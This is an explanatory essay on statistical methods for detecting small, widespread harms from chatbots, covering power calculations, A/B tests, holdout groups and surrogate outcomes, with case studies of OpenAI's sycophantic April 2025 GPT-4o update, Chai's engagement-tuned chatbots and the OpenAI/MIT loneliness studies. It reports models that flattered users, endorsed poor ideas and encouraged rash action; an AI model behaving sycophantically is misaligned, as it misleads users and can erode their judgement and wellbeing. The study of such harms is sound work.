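# Detecting diffuse harms of persuasive AI from deployment data and randomised studies

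## What a diffuse harm is and how it can be detected

A diffuse harm is small or rare for each person and becomes visible only when someone compares or counts many people. Leaded petrol caused this kind of harm. No teacher could have identified the pupil who lost a few IQ points to exhaust fumes, yet the loss across a generation was large. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people now use (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), may also cause diffuse harm. If long use leaves people slightly lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot or easier to influence, hardly any single user could tell, because a person's mood ordinarily changes by more than that from one week to the next.

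Diffuse harm has two forms, which call for different methods. The first is a small shift in many people. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives the example of users who become slightly more isolated from their families because they lean on a sycophantic system, one that tends to affirm what users say or want whether or not it is warranted. The second is a severe outcome in very few people, such as a teenager's suicide or a professional's short-term psychosis. The family can see the severe outcome, but nobody can tell from a single case whether the chatbot changed the number of such cases, because among hundreds of millions of people, some would have died by suicide or become psychotic in any given month without ever using it.

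Calling either change a harm requires a standard of value. A person may reasonably prefer an evening with a chatbot to an evening with relatives, and statistics can't show whether that is a loss. Detection comes first because there is nothing to judge until someone has shown that a change happened and that the chatbot caused it.

### Why a small shift matters

Psychologists usually state effects in standard deviation (SD) units, which relate a change to how much people ordinarily differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. If a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.1 SD in one group, and an otherwise identical group had never used it, a randomly chosen user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

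A small rise in the average can move many people into the edge of the distribution. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that 5% of users score above a danger line, beyond which depression becomes much more likely. That line sits 1.645 SD above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, the line is only 1.545 SD above the new average, and about 6.1% of users lie beyond it. The extra 1.1 percentage points amount to 1.1 million more people per 100 million users, all of whom were already within 0.1 SD of the line.

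The same shift causes a larger proportional increase at more extreme thresholds. If only 0.1% of users exceed a threshold, the shift raises that share to about 0.14%, an increase of roughly 40%, compared with 22% at the milder threshold.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is improbable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. The paper treats this as a reason to look for similar variation among chatbot users, but does not claim that the variation exists. If it does, the average shift alone cannot show how many people end up above the danger line. If the 0.1 SD average comes from a random tenth of users who each move up by a full SD while the others don't move, 7.1% end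 up above the line, compared with 6.1% when everyone shifts equally. If half the users move up by 0.3 SD and the other half move down by 0.3 SD, the average does not change, but the share above the line still rises from 5% to about 5.8%.

Severe outcomes can also be diffuse. In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox: most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, but younger mothers have most of the children with the condition because they have most of the babies. To use invented numbers for a chatbot, if 1% of 100 million users are fragile and 5% of those come to harm, 50,000 fragile users are harmed. If 0.2% of the other 99 million come to harm, that adds 198,000 people. A company that monitored only its visibly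 fragile users would miss about four in five cases.

### The missing comparison

A chatbot's effect on a person is the difference between how that person fares with it and how they would have fared without it over the same period. Statisticians call this a treatment effect. If Y(1) is someone's loneliness after a month with the chatbot, and Y(0) is what their loneliness would be after the same month without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). We can't observe both for the same person. For a user, Y(0) is missing, and the methods in this field are different ways of finding a substitute for it.

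People who do not use the chatbot are the obvious stand-in, and a poor one. The trouble is selection: people who choose to use a product, or to use it heavily, already differ from those who do not. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who used chatbots for friend-like conversations reported significantly more loneliness and less social support than non-users. A gap of that kind mixes two quantities:

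observed gap = effect of the chatbot on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose a survey finds that students who befriend chatbots score 0.3 SD higher on loneliness than their classmates, but they would have scored 0.4 SD higher if chatbots had never existed. The chatbots have then made them 0.1 SD less lonely, although the survey seems to show the opposite. These numbers are invented, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot rule out this possibility.

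Heavy chatbot use and loneliness can be correlated because the loneliness came first, which is reverse causation. For example, a student whose relationship ends in October may talk to a chatbot every night in November because she is lonely, and a December survey will find both. Adjusting for loneliness scores from September would help with classmates who were always lonelier than average, but not with this student, who became lonely later. Reverse causation could also explain the correlation between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness that OpenAI and MIT researchers found.

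Random assignment deals with both problems. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the student with the broken relationship is as likely to land in one group as in the other. The groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, and the average outcome in one group estimates what the other group's average would have been under the same condition.

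Spillovers, the effects of one person's treatment on other people, can bias even a randomised trial if they reach the comparison group. Suppose a trial gives a companion chatbot to half the students in a hall of residence. They stay in their rooms more, and their friends, who have no chatbot, find the common room empty and grow lonelier too. Because the comparison group also gets worse, the difference between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the harm. A benefit can spill over in the same way, if the chatbot cheers up its users and they become better company. If a change in manners reaches a whole society at once, users and non-users alike, comparing individuals will not reveal it.

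### What each kind of study can supply

Companies can assign people at random more easily than anyone else. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. The test can include millions of people who are using the product for their own reasons, which no university can match. But it only compares versions, so it cannot detect isolation that both cause equally. It is also limited to what the product records, such as ratings, messages and return visits. These are at best surrogate outcomes, meaning quick measurements used in place of slower outcomes that matter more. Return visits are an ambiguous surrogate because contented and dependent users both come back. Many tests are too short to show slow effects, which would have time to appear if the company kept a holdout group of users on the old version for a long time.

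In a trial, researchers can ask recruited volunteers about the outcome directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. They varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI (distress at losing access to a chatbot, or a felt need for it) and problematic use. This design limits scale and realism. Volunteers are not typical users, a month is a short time for a habit to form, and someone who chats because a researcher asked may not grow attached in the way that someone looking for company does.

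A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a time. It comes closest to supplying the missing Y(0) because it compares life with the chatbot to life without it. But people who have just given up a habit differ from people who never had it, and may feel irritation or relief in the first weeks that would later fade. The sample also excludes people who would refuse the money, who are likely to be the most attached to the chatbot.

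In a natural experiment, an outside event such as an outage, a ban or a redesign changes people's access for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Researchers then compare people who were affected with people who weren't, or the weeks before the event with the weeks after. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study of AI companions in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Such events let researchers study distress in deeply attached users, which no ethics board would let them cause on purpose. But the results are hard to interpret when everyone receives the update on the same day, because there is no comparison group. Grief at losing a companion is also weak evidence about whether having it did good or harm.

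Log analysis, the study of stored conversations, has the widest reach of any method. Automated classifiers, programs that label each conversation as showing or not showing some feature, can search millions of conversations for something that occurs in one of several thousand. But logs don't show what happens to the user after the conversation ends. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) starts from this limit, arguing that whether a reply hurts someone depends on that person's circumstances, and that damage may build up over a long exchange with no single bad answer in it. Its classifiers therefore look for narrowly defined AI behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. The method then adds up the detections across a conversation, so that many detections clustered over several turns count for more than a single one in an otherwise benign exchange. This approach is sensible, but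 evidence from outside the logs is still needed to show that these behaviours do lead to harm.

### How many people a study needs

A study can have a perfect design and still miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention researchers aim for 80% power at the 5% level, which means that they accept a one-in-five chance of missing the effect and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference of d SD units between the averages of two equal groups, the number of people per group is

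n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% level and to 80% power. With d = 0.1 this gives about 1,570 people per group. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number.

For an outcome that either happens or does not, with probability p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

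Suppose a severe outcome affects 0.15% of users, a rate of the same order as some that OpenAI has published for severe conversations, and a new version of the chatbot raises it to 0.18%. To detect that increase, a study needs about 287,000 people per group. It would then expect about 430 cases under the old version and 520 under the new one, a difference of just under 90. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary by about 30 in either direction, so a much smaller study could not reliably distinguish the increase from chance.

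| Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Average shift of 0.2 SD | about 390 |
| Average shift of 0.1 SD | about 1,570 |
| Average shift of 0.05 SD | about 6,280 |
| Share above a danger line rises from 5% to 6.12% | about 6,600 |
| Rare outcome doubles from 0.15% to 0.30% | about 15,700 |
| Rare outcome rises from 0.15% to 0.18% | about 287,000 |

The row for the danger line and the row for 1,570 people describe the same shift of 0.1 SD. Detecting that shift by counting who has crossed the line takes about four times as many participants, because the count leaves out score changes among people who moved without crossing it. Researchers therefore tend to compare averages and then estimate how many more people would cross the line, which again requires assuming that everyone shifts by the same amount.

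Recruiting 3,140 people for a few weeks of chatbot use and questionnaires is expensive but possible. Fewer are needed if participants also fill in the questionnaire at the start. Where the starting score correlates at 0.7 with the final one, adjusting for it cuts the required sample roughly in half, to about 800 per group. The trial by Fang and colleagues was smaller, with 981 participants. If they were divided evenly among the three modes, a comparison of two modes had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.22 SD, or about 0.16 SD with the same kind of adjustment. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the conditions they assigned, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

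Recruited trials can detect small average shifts but not rare disasters. In a trial large enough to find a shift of 0.1 SD, the expected number of severe cases would be 2.4 in one group and 2.8 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even if a thousand participants finish a trial and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300,000 people per 100 million. Researchers also tend, for good reasons, to screen out volunteers who seem at risk, which removes the people most likely to be seriously harmed.

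A company with 500 million users could fill both groups of 287,000 with just over 0.1% of its users. It would still have to know which of them came to harm, and a chatbot company does not ordinarily see hospital records or death certificates. It can count alarming conversations, but that count is again a surrogate for harm.

### What the questionnaires measure

All of this depends on having a good measure of the harm. For loneliness, researchers have long used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which dates from the 1970s and exists in several lengths. Respondents state how often they lack companionship, feel left out and so on, and researchers add up the answers. Any questionnaire contains noise, which reduces a study's statistical power. If only 70% of the variation in a score reflects real differences between people, detecting a true shift of 0.1 SD requires about 2,240 people per group instead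 of 1,570.

Many scales measure dependence on chatbots, and most are only a few years old. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale as having eight items, each with seven possible answers, on matters such as excessive trust in a chatbot's replies, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, took the craving items from a questionnaire about dependence in close relationships and replaced the romantic partner with an AI. Five experts rated the adapted items as highly relevant, but their ratings don't show that a high score means the same thing for an AI as it does for a partner.

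*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto built from five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale separates emotional closeness, social substitution (AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (the sense that an AI deserves respect or moral consideration). Because the scale treats social substitution as part of attachment, a researcher who reports that attachment rose and human contact fell may have measured the same change twice.

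Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use and found that labels often didn't match what was measured. One study used "reliance" to mean emotional bonding, and another used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and cheating. When the reviewers regrouped the measures by content, compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and emotional dependence was associated with loneliness and anxious attachment. But almost all the studies were surveys, mostly conducted at a single point in time, and more than half drew on college or university students. These surveys can't rule out selection or reverse causation.

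Researchers disagree about whether high scorers are addicted, attached or neither. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and argues that this makes the questions presuppose addiction. It holds that calling someone addicted requires convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences, and that frequent or habitual use is not evidence of either. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, summarises a 2026 critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which found that people can form personally meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots and that their involvement varies widely, but that the 12 studies reviewed do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

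Other people describe themselves as addicted. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) presents the university's analysis of 334 Reddit entries in which users described addictive chatbot use. The researchers think the design of the products may be partly to blame. These accounts are good evidence that the experience exists and disrupts some lives. But they come from people who went to a forum because they had a problem, so they don't show how common the experience is.

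Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret distress when a chatbot changes or disappears. After the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, while *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* asks whether they might be an understandable response to loss. A questionnaire item about distress at losing access cannot distinguish the two, because people in either state could choose the highest rating. Researchers could distinguish them by checking whether the person has lost control of their use and whether their daily life suffers. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves the word "dependence" for cases of lost control and impaired daily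 life, and treats trust, delegation and closeness as separate things. None of the 22 empirical records in that review offered strong causal evidence. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search histories, so others cannot fully check the choice of studies, but the distinction does not depend on that choice.

The dispute matters less for a randomised comparison than for a headcount. If researchers assign people at random and one group ends with higher dependence scores, the treatment changed something, whatever we call it. A headcount needs a threshold for deciding who counts as dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users that used the researchers' own questionnaire and classed 76% as showing "light to moderate" dependence, a figure that depends entirely on where they set the threshold. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has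 no clinical cut-off, and *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against treating its own composite score as a diagnosis or an estimate of prevalence. So there is no agreed place yet to put the worked example's danger line for dependence. A trial can establish that scores rose by 0.1 SD, but estimating how many people were harmed would require studies that follow users long enough to learn which scores precede lost friendships or failed courses.

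## Why A/B tests did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The users who tried the new version liked it, so the company released it to everyone. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it, because the model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or about to act rashly. The test reliably measured which version users preferred, but not how the flattery affected them.

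### The release and the rollback

OpenAI explained the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the model writes replies, the training system scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

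Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The A/B test also suggested that users liked the model. However, some of the expert testers, who talk to each candidate model, reported that it felt "slightly off". No evaluation in the launch process tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few people. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

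Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which adds details that OpenAI did not publish. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred replies from the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the reporters nor OpenAI said how large the increase was. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily.

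OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

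The company then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and consider an early testing phase that users could opt into. People in an ordinary A/B test seldom know they are in one. The company said it would improve its A/B experiments too, but did not explain how.

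OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing declining traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that company officials had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

### How a platform A/B test works

An A/B test randomly assigns each account to a version, and the company compares the groups on metrics its servers already record. At OpenAI, these metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

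*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms normally use A/B tests, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users typically runs 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year, and sometimes more. A typical test lasts three days to three months. Some companies use a single number, the overall evaluation criterion, to decide whether a version has succeeded. The simplest launch rule is to release the new version if that number rises by more than chance would explain. The experts agreed that, in practice, test results are one of several inputs to the decision. This was also the case at OpenAI.

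A/B tests are very good at detecting small changes in behaviour. Suppose half of all users come back on a given day and a new version raises that to 51%. Detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 39,000 people per group. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups together would have made up less than 0.02% of them.

### What the test could not show

Because OpenAI assigned users at random, it could conclude that HH caused the extra approval and the extra visits. It could not learn from the test why people came back, since contented and dependent users both do. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is probably true of most returning users, but the metric doesn't distinguish them from users who return for other reasons.

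Ratings have a different weakness because people usually give them before acting on the advice. A man may press thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises his poor business plan, then lose his savings on it the following year. Anthropic has since found that users tend to give high ratings even to conversations that its classifiers flag as potentially disempowering.

The test was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge whether the training had worked. If these ratings are a biased guide to quality, they are biased in the same direction both times. The expert testers judged the model by other standards, which may be why they noticed something.

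The test also could not reveal any sycophancy that both versions shared, and the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that update's gains in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI tested HH against GG, as it probably did, even a perfect measure of dependence would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG, which already flattered people.

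A small rise in severe harm would have been hard to detect without hundreds of thousands of people per group. OpenAI was also not counting such cases, as the reporters found that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The public noticed within a weekend what the test had missed. The loudest critics may have had different tastes from the average user, or the test may have missed the problem because each participant saw only their own conversations. Someone whose idea ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell that it says the same to other users, but after a general release people can compare screenshots.

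### Chai's engagement tests of 2023

Chatbot companies were optimising for return visits before the GPT-4o update. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot generated several replies to each message, usually four. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The researchers had trained this scoring model on past conversations, treating a reply as good if the user kept talking, did not press the button for another reply, or both.

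They first tested a scoring model for about 12 hours to see whether it lengthened conversations. The best ones went on to a 30-day test with new users, in groups of at least 10,000. One such test compared three scoring models with no scoring model at all:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
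| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing among the three models by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention least after a month. If one measure of engagement predicts another this badly, there is little reason to expect either to predict loneliness or dependence. The improvement in retention also grew over the month, so a shorter test would have understated it.

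Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating talk for longer and return more often, and all their outcomes measured engagement or satisfaction. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another paper on A/B tests of chat models, concedes that retention may not match its authors' real goal. It then adds a measure of time spent, which has the same problem.

### Longer tests and holdout groups

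An obvious remedy is to run tests for longer. Google has done this in its search business to study ads blindness, the tendency of people who have seen many poor advertisements to stop clicking on any. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a long test is not enough by itself. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the gap between them mixes two things:

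gap during the test = immediate effect of the extra ads + change in the users

The immediate effect is much larger than the change in the users, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system, so it can hide that change. Google solved this by showing both groups the same ads at the end of the test. This removes the immediate effect, so any remaining gap between the groups reflects how the ads of the previous months changed users.

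The drawback is that the effect can't be measured until the test is over. Google therefore also picked a new group each day from users who ordinarily saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. Comparing this group with people who had seen the new version for weeks isolates the effect of past exposure while the test is still running, because both groups see the same version that day.

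*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' willingness to click on ads drifted towards a new stable level, in a direction that depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. Google later halved the number of ads in its mobile search, although a short A/B test might have favoured showing more.

A chatbot company could use this design almost unchanged. It could give one group of users a warmer model than the other for three months, then move everyone to the same model and compare how the two groups behave. If people who had the warmer model now ask for reassurance more often, or accept wrong answers more readily, that model has changed their behaviour.

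Companies don't often run longer A/B tests, partly because the extra time seldom changes the decision. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks agreed with the decision at two months 95% of the time. But they list content quality as one of the exceptions. When Facebook stopped applying some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, to a random group's feed, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, it lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but within three months watch time had recovered and passed that of a holdout group.

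Sycophancy, like clickbait, pleases people immediately but may disappoint them later. One trial found that the appeal of warm models fades with repeated use. HH might therefore have lost a longer A/B test, even on OpenAI's own metrics.

A longer test would reveal the harm only if the people harmed stopped coming back. Google could detect annoyed users because they click less. Dependent users use the product more, so a version that makes people dependent may look better the longer the test runs. The company still has to measure the right outcome, however long it runs the test.

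A permanent holdout group, which receives none of the changes a company is testing, can reveal their combined effect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook uses one for this purpose. The method would suit chatbots because a diffuse harm could come from a series of updates that each look harmless. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A holdout group kept on the original model would show the combined effect of these updates, but not which of them caused it. It would also keep some people on an older model that might be less safe, and the company would have to decide whether the knowledge justified that risk.

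### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

Companies that can't wait use surrogate outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several of them into a prediction of the slow outcome. In the simplest case the calculation is

predicted long-term effect = (effect on first quick outcome × its weight) + (effect on second quick outcome × its weight) + …

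The experiment supplies the effects, and the weights come from a separate dataset that includes both the quick outcomes and the slow one. In a study of smaller classes, for example, the quick outcomes might be maths and reading scores, the slow outcome might be finishing high school, and the weights would show how well each score predicts finishing.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment that followed people for nine years. Results from the first six quarters closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over the full nine years. The standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) were 35% smaller than those from using all nine years of data.

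The method requires the groups in the experiment to be comparable, which random assignment provides, and the relationship between quick and slow outcomes to be the same in both datasets. It also requires the surrogacy assumption, which is that the treatment affects the slow outcome only through the quick ones. Researchers can't test this assumption without long-term results from the experiment.

This assumption is hard to believe for chatbots. Suppose a company's past surveys found that each extra day of use per week was associated with 0.02 SD higher life satisfaction a year later. If a new version raises use by half a day a week, the method predicts a gain of 0.01 SD. But if the new version also flatters people into worse decisions, the prediction leaves out that harm, because it does not come from the change in days of use. The 0.02 SD weight may also be wrong, since people whose lives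 were going well may have had more time for the chatbot.

Errors like these can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates made without the random assignment were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments.

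The method works best when the slow outcome eventually appears in the company's records. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers predicted 18-month revenue and later compared their predictions with actual revenue. After the first month of data, their estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A chatbot company could wait 18 months and still not know which users had become dependent unless it asked them.

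### Surveys and heavy users

A simple remedy is to send the same questionnaire to a random sample of users in each group of an A/B test. Researchers did something similar with a random group of Facebook users who had seen no ads for years. They recruited more than 53,000 people from that group and from ordinary users, and measured how much they valued Facebook, which Facebook's logs could not have measured. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

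Detecting a shift of 0.1 SD requires 1,570 answers per group. If one person in 20 responds, that means asking about 31,400 people per group, which is easy for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A worse problem is that the model version may affect who answers. If people who feel attached to a flattering model are more willing to fill in a form about it, the two sets of respondents no longer differ only by chance.

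Whether an A/B test detects a harm also depends on which outcome it measures. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a better measure than a thumbs-up on a single reply, but people can remain satisfied with a chatbot that is making their judgement worse. To detect that, a company would have to test users' judgement directly, for example by checking whether they notice errors in the model's advice.

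Analysing heavy users separately makes harm easier to detect when it is concentrated among them. Suppose a new version raises loneliness by 0.3 SD in the heaviest 5% of users and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is then only 0.015 SD, and detecting it takes about 70,000 people per group. A company that studies only the heaviest 5% needs about 174 of them per group, whom it could find among roughly 3,500 users per group.

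The company has to identify heavy users by how much they used the chatbot before the test. If it uses their behaviour during the test, the heavy users given the new version will include people who became heavy users because of it, making the comparison unfair. Those people matter too, but the company can study them by counting how many users in each group crossed some threshold of use.

Very small groups remain hard to study. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and that some users were protesting its removal. If a change shifted every member of a group that small by one SD, the average across all users would move by only 0.001 SD.

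### What counts towards a launch

OpenAI has since developed better tests of its models' replies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* describes an evaluation that OpenAI designed with more than 80 licensed experts. The evaluation tests whether the model recognises emergencies, asks suitable follow-up questions and directs vulnerable people to human help. It also includes everyday relationship problems, where constant agreement could reinforce a mistaken view. OpenAI claims that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model, gives sycophantic replies less than a third as often as earlier versions.

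Tests like these might well have caught the April update, but they grade what the model writes, and a launch rule based on well-being would require measuring the model's users. For example, a company could refuse to launch any version that raised loneliness by 0.02 SD. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 39,000 people per group, as does detecting a rise in the daily return rate from 50% to 51%. The company's servers record return visits automatically, but someone has to collect the 39,000 questionnaires from each group.

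Return visits also remain a business goal for OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a target of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Advertising experiments as measures of influence

In advertising, companies already have a commercial reason to measure influence on users, since advertisers want to know how many customers bought something because of an ad. Counting everyone who clicked and then bought overstates the number, because some of them would have bought anyway. Companies can instead withhold the ads from a random group and compare purchases, which gives the treatment effect of the ads on people's choices.

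*The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* (Horton and Golden, 2017) reports an experiment in which a company switched off its Google search ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States. The company lost only 63% as many customers as a non-experimental estimate had implied, so about 370 of every 1,000 customers whom that estimate credited to the ads would have come without them.

If a chatbot carries advertisements, the company can withhold them from random users in the same way. It could also study influence without ads by randomising whether the chatbot recommends a particular product when someone asks for advice, then checking what they bought. This would measure how easily the chatbot sways people, which ratings and return visits can't do.

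A recommendation that changes what someone buys may be a good one. To judge whether it did harm, the company would need to know whether people who received it ended up with products that suited them better or worse. Purchases are also unusually easy to track. If a chatbot changes how someone votes or what they think of their husband, there is no sales record, and the company would again have to ask people.

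## The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT use and loneliness

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT use and loneliness. For the first, OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed some of the users. For the second, the two organisations ran a four-week randomised trial. The best-known finding is that the heaviest users were lonelier. The correlation is real, but participants chose how long to chat, so the randomisation does not show that heavier use made them lonelier.

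### Three million conversations

The platform study covered over 3 million conversations, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on them, roughly a dozen per conversation. Press accounts have put the number of conversations at anything from 4 million to 40 million, and the highest figure probably comes from mistaking classifications for conversations.

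Each classifier is a prompt containing one question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant called the user "honey" or "sweetie". A language model answers yes, no or unsure. OpenAI wrote 25 of these prompts, and five broad ones run first to test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 test for particular cues, such as a user's distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has returned a yes. This saves computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrow classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss. OpenAI checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. Nobody at the company read the conversations it analysed, which protected users' privacy but meant nobody could investigate a surprising result.

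These conversations were unusual for ChatGPT. All of them took place in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. OpenAI chose this mode because it expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. Each day the company identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added anyone new to a group of heavy users, whom it followed for the rest of the study. It compared them with a random sample of people who used the voice mode.

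In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered an 11-question pop-up survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who never used the site. Among the about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to classify, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to.

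OpenAI then examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. The typical heavy user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Because the group was already selected for heavy use, the share of all ChatGPT users who talk this way is presumably much smaller than a tenth. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people whom ChatGPT often called by pet names may not be the people who often sounded lonely. In that case, more than a tenth of heavy users showed at least one cue regularly.

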